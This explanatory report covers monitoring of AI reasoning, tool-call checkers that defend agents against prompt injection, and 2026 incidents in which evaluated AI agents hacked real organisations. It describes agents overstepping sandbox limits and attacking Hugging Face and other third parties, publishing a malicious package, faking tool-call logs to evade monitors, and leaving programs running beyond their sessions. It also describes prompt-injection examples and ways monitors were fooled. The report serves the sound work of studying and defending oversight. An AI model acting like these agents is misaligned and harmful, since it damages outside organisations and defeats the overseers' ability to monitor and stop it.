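Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses a looped design, which runs some layers more than once per token. Kahn's Fortune article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (2026), described the alarm that followed. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

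Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he meant the depth between written tokens, this rules out extensive latent feedback, which would increase the depth by much more than a factor of two. He also said that monitoring was likely to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

OpenAI is likewise "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its text, and fairly confident that training did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and that it correlates with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating why.

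Raschka considers a looped design likely but compares it to adding ordinary layers. In his view, a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and therefore writes less, whatever its architecture. He points out that Sol also writes less than the smaller Luna, and few people thought that made Sol much harder to understand. This plausibly explains much of the shortening, but not the two tests on which Astra did worse at equal length. Extra layers also increase how much computation a model can do without writing it out.

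In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. This is compatible with Pachocki's figure. OpenAI's previous models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep. Sheffield and colleagues think that even doubling depth through looping is equivalent to years of ordinary scaling.

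No published work so far separates the effect of depth from that of the other changes between Sol and Astra. A developer could test this by training two smaller models with the same data and methods, one with loops and one without, then comparing how much each can do without writing out its reasoning and how well a monitor can read the reasoning it does write.

### Missing reasoning or unreadable reasoning

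Even without knowing the cause, researchers can ask whether Astra's text omits the relevant reasoning (a loss of coverage) or includes it in a form the monitor fails to recognise (a loss of readability).

One way to tell is to switch the reasoning off. If the model still misbehaves in the same way, it did not need the written reasoning to do so. Another is to repeat Bürger and colleagues' experiment on the health questions, showing Astra the patient's opinion only after it has written its reasoning. If the opinion still had its full effect, its influence would not depend on the written reasoning. If most of the effect disappeared, the influence would normally go through the written reasoning, where the monitor missed it.

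If a stronger monitor, or one with more context, succeeds with the same text, then the text already contained the information. AISI found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's but still generally understandable. It contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though AISI expects some of them would make sense in context. Davies and Bearman also suggest rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording was helping it in a way that readers could not see.

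The published results point mainly to lost coverage. Astra writes less reasoning, the gap often closes when it writes more, and it can do much more without writing any. The euphemisms and compressed phrases suggest that readability also fell, but by less. The results of the tests on destructive actions and patients' opinions could reflect either kind of loss.

### Claude and Gemini

According to Davies and Bearman's summary, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported milder changes in their 2026 models. Anthropic has raised concerns about monitorability, particularly for its Mythos models, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview when given the most effective prompt. The company's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor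 than its past models, but that its reasoning is "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". At equal length, Argon had no more control over its text than Gemini 3.1 Pro. These reports don't show which company's model is easiest to monitor, because each company uses its own definitions and tests.

### What developers could disclose

To make such comparisons possible, Davies and Bearman want developers to report five indicators for each major model:

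- **Access and architecture:** whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check the relevant details of the design.
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **Faithfulness:** results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, since no single test catches every way it can fail.
- **Detection:** the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system.
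- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

In the audit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully reported uplift but only partly reported the other four. Access matters most for checking the rest, because nobody can repeat a test on reasoning they cannot read. Even summaries can be hard to get. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated security tasks.

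Publishing bad results does not oblige a company to act on them. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI reported Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Some proposals therefore go beyond disclosure. Redwood Research wants companies to have outsiders verify the opaque serial depth they report, and to publish a policy on which architectures could damage monitorability and what evidence would rule that out. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan propose preserving transparent architectures through commitments or regulation, and requiring developers to show that any move away from written reasoning does not reduce monitorability.

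Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such information could easily leak. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies could reveal less by reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's statement is similar, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders cannot work out a depth from his factor of two.

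## Tool calls as a checkpoint for every action

A model can leave a plan out of its chain of thought, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did, but it can't delete a file without calling another program to do it. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls that program the interpreter. If the interpreter is the model's only connection to the outside world, a checker there can stop any action before it happens.

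An agent's reply to the user isn't a tool call, but it may persuade someone to transfer money. If the program that displays the reply loads images automatically, a web address in the reply can also carry data to a stranger's server. A read-only call can leak data too, because fetching a page reveals its full address to whoever runs the site, and that address might contain a customer's name. The claim that an agent acts only through its tool calls therefore holds only if the designers also send replies and lookups through the checker.

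### Requests, checks and credentials

For an agent, complete mediation means that every request is checked before it reaches a tool. This depends partly on which component holds the credentials, such as passwords and access keys. If the agent's own process has the database password, any code in that process can connect to the database directly and bypass the checker. The checker or the tool server behind it should therefore hold the credentials.

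The credentials that tools use should also grant only narrow access. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for tool-call checkers, describes a calendar tool with administrator access to a company's entire Google Workspace. An attacker who gains control of the agent could use that tool's credentials to reach email and files as well. Errico suggests issuing a separate credential for each action, valid only for that action.

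The checker has to run outside the model because the model reads text from untrusted sources. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and the model follows them. In one of Errico's examples, an error message recommends deleting a database table as a repair. An attacker who can get the model to delete the table can probably also get it to approve the deletion.

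Asking the model to write the rules in advance carries a similar risk. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defences in which ordinary code enforces what the agent's own model has written. One of them, Progent, has the model decide which actions to permit. Those permissions let attacks through on 14 of the 15 open models in the study.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to stop untrusted data from steering an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. In the account of Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would handle such a request as follows:

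1. A planning model, which sees the request but none of the messages, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the channel's messages in a variable. The planning model never reads them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with labels recording where it came from and who may read it.
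4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy that developers have written for this tool. The policy might require, for example, that the recipient's address come from a trusted source.

If an attacker has posted an instruction to send out the salary list, it may influence the second model, but that model can only return a value, and the plan contains no step that sends the list. An attacker who posts a false address for Bob can still get that address into the variable, which is why CaMeL needs the labels. The policy in step 4 would block the false address because it came from the channel, but it would also block the correct one, since the label records where an address came from, not whether it is correct.

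*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only the paths in its plan and only trusted information determines that plan. Untrusted data can still influence which path the agent takes. For example, if the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a forged date can trigger the payment.

This guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Protecting data as well as the plan also requires correct policies and labels that record every influence. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's labels miss some influences. A program of the kind they describe could reveal whether a secret bank balance is above some threshold:

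1. Set two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send an email.

If the balance is high, step 2 makes *tmp* false and labels it secret. Step 3 then doesn't run, so *rich* stays true and keeps its public label, and CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and no email goes out. Anyone who sees the email can therefore infer that the balance is high, even though no secret label reached the call.

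CaMeL's planner doesn't read the attacker's text, so an attacker would have to rely on the planner writing such a program for some other reason. But the example shows why careful tracking isn't the same as a proof. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing an input an observer isn't allowed to learn about doesn't change the probabilities of what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Programs can override part of this protection, but only through an explicit instruction that an auditor can find.

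### When one agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents give one another instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. All three agents ran CaMeL without additional data policies.

The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never received this instruction, but its program pasted the summary into the request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner then read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

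Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction that may not depend on any tool's output and data that the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

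### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes agents less useful partly because the planner has to fix its plan before it sees any data. If a search result shows that the task needs another step, the agent can't add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in usefulness with the data policies switched off. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks without CaMeL, 73.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 66.0% with multi-CaMeL. For the older GPT-4.1, the figures were 78.4%, 38.1% and 24.7%. Stronger models generally lost less, probably because they write better plans.

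CaMeL's policies also block legitimate tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, the policies blocked 26. Garby and colleagues report that on the banking tasks, switching the policies on halved the share of tasks CaMeL completed. Their own agent, with its protections always on, did about as well as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

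Xu and colleagues ran each defence on 15 open models, most with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and exposed each defence to 13,935 attacks.

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Calls only | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | Rules on permitted actions | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | Graph of planned calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
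| DRIFT | Planned sequence and checklist | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | Program to run | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Proposed calls, which fixed rules check | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

In CaMeL, a planner's mistake usually makes the task fail without compromising security. One model failed to return a working program in 68% of attempts. In Progent, a mistake in the rules can let an attack through.

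Before the agent reads any data, CapLite, the design that Xu and colleagues propose, also fixes every action that sends or changes something. Ordinary code then requires each recipient, amount, object and destination to match a value in the user's request exactly. In Bob's case, the request doesn't contain his address, so CapLite would ask the user to confirm it. Nobody answered such questions in the tests, so those tasks counted as failures. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, so an attacker might still influence what Bob reads.

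### The Agentic Reference Monitor

The Agentic Reference Monitor, described in *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), checks an agent's tool calls before they reach the tools, without changing the agent. It runs as a separate process that receives every call and keeps a graph of where data came from. The graph contains calls, refused calls, returned data, and individual fields within that data. Each piece of data has one of five trust levels, which are, from lowest to highest, tool descriptions, untrusted tool outputs, trusted tool outputs, user messages, and system instructions.

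For a new call c, the monitor computes

MinTrust(c) = the lowest trust level of any data that c depends on, directly or through earlier calls.

By default, the monitor refuses a call whose trust level is below that of a trusted tool's output. Suppose an agent reads an email from a stranger, passes it to a formatting tool and sends the result to the finance department. A checker that looks back only one step finds output from a permitted formatting tool. The monitor uses a graph to trace the data back to the stranger's email, so it refuses the call.

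Chinaei proves that every path in the graph from an untrusted source to a permitted call passes through at least one check. The theorem doesn't establish that the check gives the right answer. It also assumes that the operator has routed every call through the monitor, and Chinaei acknowledges that the code alone can't ensure this.

It is also hard to know what a call depends on. In CaMeL, the interpreter moves each value from one step to the next, so it can label values along the way. In a conventional agent, the model reads everything and writes each call's arguments itself. The monitor's algorithm takes a list of the call's inputs as given, and if the list omits an email that influenced the model, the graph won't connect that email to the call. The proof then relies on fixed limits, such as blocking long arguments, sensitive file paths and text that looks like a password. Listing everything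 the model has read would prevent such omissions, but under the default rule one untrusted email would block every later call.

In the only security test so far, the monitor blocked three hand-built attacks that a simpler version missed. Each decision took less than a millisecond, and the enforcement code is only about 910 lines, short enough for someone to review in full. But Chinaei didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete. The monitor could block many of them, since the rule that stopped the stranger's email would also stop an agent from sending its user's colleague an honest summary of the inbox.

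### What a refusal reveals

The graph includes refused calls because a refusal can carry information. If a checker answers "permission denied" for files that exist and "not found" for those that don't, an agent under an attacker's influence can learn whether a file exists without reading it, then report this in a harmless-looking message. If each attempt reveals one bit about a secret, 20 attempts can single out one value among about a million. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop that CaMeL's labels don't cover.

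The Agentic Reference Monitor treats the first call after a refusal as influenced by it and refuses that call too. This blocks harmless calls and misses an agent that waits one more step before acting on the refusal. The published rule would also seem to block every later call, since each refusal triggers another. A less disruptive precaution is to decide from the file's path alone and give the same answer whether or not the file exists, so that the agent learns the rule but nothing about the file.

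### Where to put the checker

Errico compares four places to put a checker. A protocol gateway stands between the agent and its tool servers and handles requests in a shared format, such as the Model Context Protocol. A software library runs inside the agent's program. An operating-system monitor watches what that program asks the computer to do. The fourth place is a vendor's hosted agent service, where customers depend on the vendor to consult their checker before each call.

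| Placement | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Every call in the shared format, with its arguments | Direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands |
| Software library | Any tool that developers connect to it, with the whole conversation as context | Calls from code that developers did not connect |
| Operating system | Files, network connections and new programs | The purpose of an operation and the content of encrypted traffic |
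| Vendor | Whatever the vendor exposes | Anything the vendor leaves out, which customers may be unable to detect |

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which is unrelated to Tannenbaum's reference monitor of the same name, combines a library with a gateway. The library intercepts each tool call and holds it while the gateway searches the call's arguments for dangerous patterns. This added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model often takes a second or more to respond. The system blocked all 48 attacks in a collection of known techniques. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all 6 were database queries that contained an ordinary "or". Yuan and colleagues state that the system doesn't cover calls made outside the program that contains the library.

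A bigger obstacle than speed is that the checker with the most information about a call's purpose is usually easier to avoid than one in the operating system, which covers every operation but has no information about what it is for. An operator can combine the two by using the operating system and the network to block every route except the one through the gateway. This works only if the configuration is right, and several incidents in 2026 began with a boundary that wasn't where its operators thought it was.

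### Sending an email and running a program

The tool also affects how much a checker learns from a call. A call to a send_email tool contains the recipient, subject and message. A checker can compare the recipient with a list and refuse the call before anything leaves the company.

A call to a run_code tool contains a program, which might open a file, read a list of addresses and send a message to each one. The checker can see the file's name but not the addresses, and another process might change the file between the check and the run. What a program does can also depend on the time, other files and replies from the internet, so the checker can't always tell from the call what will happen.

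The checks therefore have to move to the operating system and the network. The operating system can limit which files the program opens and which other programs it starts, and the network can limit which servers it contacts. Both controls are coarser than the check on send_email. For example, a rule that allows a connection to the mail server allows a message to anyone that server can reach.

An operator can recover the detail by running the program in a sandbox (a closed environment) without credentials or network access. The program can then send an email only by calling send_email through the gateway, where the recipient is visible again. In CaMeL, which relies on the same principle, the planner writes code in a restricted language whose interpreter handles every tool call. Running code is compatible with complete mediation if tool calls are the code's only route to the outside, but a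 coding agent that has to download packages and test web services usually needs several others.

A specific call can also mislead the checker, because it shows what the agent asked for, not what the tool does. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that is described as writing text to a file, but whose code also sends the size of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. They propose analysing a tool's code in advance to list everything it might do, then wrapping each sensitive operation in a small sandbox. During a call, the sandbox can allow a write to the project folder and refuse one to the user's system settings. So far they have tried this on one real tool server. A remote server would also have to prove that it is running the code they analysed.

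### Harm from permitted calls

Even a checker that understands every call may approve a harmful series of them. Adam and colleagues saw this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asked the agent to create a project with a configuration file copied from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. Each step was fine on its own, but the file contained a private access key, which the two steps together exposed.

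The checker needs a record of the agent's earlier actions to catch such cases. Errico's specification includes a rule that blocks email to outside addresses once the agent has read personal data. The rule would stop an agent from sending customer records to a stranger, but it would also stop the agent from emailing a courier to confirm a delivery date after looking up a customer's order.

A narrower rule would block the email only if it contained personal data. Enforcing that rule requires tracking the data through the model, which may summarise or reword it. CaMeL can do this because the interpreter labels everything the second model produces from a labelled input. In a conventional agent, the checker can only infer from the text whether the email contains personal data.

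### Replies to people

Rules about tool calls don't cover harm that a person carries out after reading the agent's reply. In the AgentDojo tests, Xu and colleagues left 20 of 949 cases out of the attack count because the attacker only wanted a particular sentence to appear in the final answer. They state that CapLite doesn't defend against such attacks.

An operator can cover replies too by routing them through the checker, but the checker then has to judge whether a paragraph is misleading, which it can't do with a table of permissions. Human approval, a common last resort for risky calls, has the same difficulty. Errico warns that attackers can forge approval requests so that the person sees one action while the system runs another. Agents can also make hundreds of calls a minute, and reviewers facing that many requests tend to start approving them without reading them.

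### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run. This limits what any checker of tool calls can do, however well it understands them. In Basin's (2012) summary, the sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether a run complies with the policy, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a run that complies. Policies that meet both conditions are called safety properties. If a run violates one, there is a first moment when the violation becomes certain, and the monitor can stop the system just before it.

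The rule about outside email is a safety property. To check whether sending each email would break the rule, a monitor needs to store only whether the agent has read personal data.

The rule "every incident ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed" is not a safety property. While the agent is still running, an open ticket doesn't violate the rule, because the agent might close it later, so there is never a point at which the monitor should step in. Adding a deadline creates such a point, but a monitor that can only block the agent's actions can't keep the deadline from passing with the ticket still open. A monitor that can also take actions of its own could close the ticket itself.

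Another solution is to check the plan before it runs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the planner's program into a diagram of every order in which its steps could run. A standard verification tool then searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner can use that path to repair the program.

The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, including one that opened a ticket and never resolved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL's checks caught one. The researchers mostly chose rules that CaMeL can't enforce, so this result doesn't show how often such plans occur in practice. Because CaMeLoT checks plans before they run, it could fully reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. The other six depend on facts that emerge during the run, such as who can open a shared file. CaMeLoT also assumes that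 a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan.

Some policies concern what the agent would have done in other circumstances, such as "An applicant's illness must not affect the decision." If an agent reads a file that mentions diabetes and rejects the applicant, that run alone doesn't show whether it would have rejected the same person without the diabetes. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, for example that no data from the medical part of the file may reach the call that records the decision. CaMeL's labels could support such a rule. With a conventional agent, the rule would block every decision, because the model has read the whole file.

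Errico tries to make the check account for purpose by measuring how far each action has moved from the user's request. In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a meeting with a client. The agent reads the client's emails, notices a mention of competitors' prices, looks those up and finally opens confidential strategy documents. Each step is plausible, but the last is far from what the user wanted, so the checker could pause and ask. This method can detect an agent that has drifted from its task, but not one that stays on the task for the wrong reasons.

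The call that saves a program to the project folder looks the same whether a coding agent left out a security check by mistake or on purpose. An agent that deliberately does badly on a test may never make a forbidden call. With complete mediation, where every call is checked before it runs, the operator of a hiring agent can see every rejection and stop any of them before it takes effect. But the call contains only the applicant's number and the word "reject", so the operator can't tell from it whether an applicant's diabetes affected the decision.

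## Incidents in 2026 where the assumed boundary was wrong

The designs for checking tool calls assume that an agent's actions go through a known interface, where something examines them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AISI each found that agents in their own security tests had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems.

An action can get past a checkpoint in three ways, each with its own remedy:

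1. It never crosses the checkpoint, because there is another route. The operator has to close that route or move the checkpoint.
2. It crosses unexamined, because no monitor is running there. The operator has to switch one on.
3. A monitor or a person examines it and wrongly lets it continue. The operator then needs better judgement, or a stricter rule about when to stop.

The same action can fail in different ways at different checkpoints.

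### Claude and an open connection

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text, the flag. In exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, the machines were supposed to have no internet connection, and Claude's prompt said so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open, and that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

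Anthropic added a fourth incident in its September assessment. The four went as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
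- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, and broke into neighbouring systems.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it later broke into a stranger's machine.

The test network had no checkpoint at its edge, where the connection was mistakenly believed to be closed. The models acted through the tool-call interface, and the transcripts recorded their commands and reasoning, but nobody was monitoring these runs live, so nobody examined the actions as they happened.

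PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the first three incidents only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted a search of 141,006 past runs. That search missed some transcripts, including the January transcript of the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

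Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor runs live. Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

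### A package service as the way out

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a specific vulnerability in a program. They ran in containers that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They installed software through a service inside OpenAI's network that fetched packages from outside.

This service was a known interface, but it allowed more than OpenAI intended. Agents could leave text there for other agents to find, and they could exploit flaws in the service to send requests to the internet through it. In July they used it to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. About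 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI kept transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and its general security tools monitored the network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used chain-of-thought monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

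| Date | Event | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents leave notes for one another in the package service | Apparently crossed unexamined |
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Unclear, because OpenAI hasn't said how the team judged it |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | Examined and misjudged |
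| July 5 | Responders discover that agents have taken over the package service, and repair it | Examined, but only partly understood |
| July 9 | Network controls refuse an agent's direct connection, so it goes out through the package service | Never crossed the network controls |
| July 8–13 | Agents plan and carry out the attack in recorded transcripts | Crossed unexamined |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads to an investigation | Caught, eight days after the first breach |

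The response to the June 27 alert was the clearest misjudgement. The responders had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network, but the on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

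Eight days later, the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not know that the message board existed. Their repairs happened to erase it, but the tests resumed on July 7, and agents had built a new one by July 8. Better detection would not have helped much, because someone at OpenAI already knew about the original board and the leaders had not been told.

METR also found actions that bypassed the record of tool calls. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents made one command appear in the record while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. Other agents set up programs to send information to the message board after their own run ended, which a monitor that followed only the run would miss.

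Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion.

OpenAI then removed the package service from these containers and restricted their network access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

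### A single paragraph from AISI

AISI's case is much harder to classify. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. It has since strengthened its systems.

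The attempt to get in did meet a working defence. Before that, the model ran code on the outside service, a step that could belong to either of the first two kinds. If AISI had allowed internet access in this test, the action took a permitted route and crossed the boundary without being examined. If not, the model found a way around the boundary. AISI hasn't said which, and it hasn't named the model, given the date or published the logs.

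A separate incident at AISI in July is better documented. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in which the testers deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

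These actions passed through a known, open connection without being examined. AISI had no monitor dedicated to watching the evaluation live. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls.

Several of these incidents involved broken tasks. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The AISI test was impossible, and two of the four Claude incidents began after the model's target became unreachable. An operator who can't watch every run closely could start with the runs where the task can't be solved.

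### Would OpenAI's monitor have caught it?

OpenAI states that if its "currently deployed" chain-of-thought monitor had been running, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

The agents' reasoning makes this plausible. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." More than 50 agents also joined the message board within hours of its first message on July 8. Even a monitor with an independent 10% chance of catching each agent would have had a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of catching at least one.

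But the chances were probably not independent, because the agents shared ideas and excuses. A justification that got past the monitor once might have got past it every time. Anthropic found an example when it later ran a monitor over its own incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

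The result was reversed for the internal research model. The monitor caught the incident only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. Another Anthropic classifier, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the research model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and following up a flag from either, would have caught both incidents.

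OpenAI also tested its monitor when it already knew what had happened. It had improved the monitor for its reviews of the incident so that it could better detect the kinds of behaviour that occurred, and it doesn't say whether the deployed version includes those improvements. If it does, the test result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. METR's investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

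The announcement gives no false-alarm rate either. That rate matters because agents in this test are supposed to attack software, so their normal work can look like misbehaviour. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, the security team would get 200 false alarms.

Paging the security team doesn't by itself stop an attack, and on June 27 the responders let the run continue even though they had an alert and a largely correct explanation. The new 30-minute rule would probably have made more difference than the monitor alone. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers, so a pause within half an hour could have prevented most of the intrusion.

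OpenAI's claim is therefore credible about detection in July, but weaker about whether the company would have stopped the attack. Davies and Bearman add that such a monitor protects only as long as the reasoning stays monitorable, which is less certain since GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's tests, too, models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that broke the rules.

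### Motives in the written reasoning

The investigators needed the agents' reasoning mainly to find out why they had acted. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, although the commands alone suggest an attempt to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

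Some of this also appeared in the messages the agents sent one another, which an action log would contain. Their doubts, though, often appeared only in their reasoning. One agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others read the message board and left, and one of them wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". In an action log, an agent that leaves for this reason may look the same as one that has found nothing useful.

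The agents' reasoning also helped to expose the false tool-call records. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's next thoughts showed that it had been testing a way to fake the record. METR found that agents were very interested in altering the record of their actions but apparently not in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why. Possibly, because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, the agents may have learned not to worry about it.

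METR's three investigators could read only a fraction of this material themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception by them but isn't confident that it would have noticed if there had been any.

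In the Claude incidents, the reasoning showed differences between attacks that looked alike from outside. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcript with small changes. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

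Mythos 5's reasoning was less trustworthy. It kept describing the internet as simulated, and in July Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. By September, Anthropic considered that conclusion a mistake. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result without the rest of the transcript, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions.

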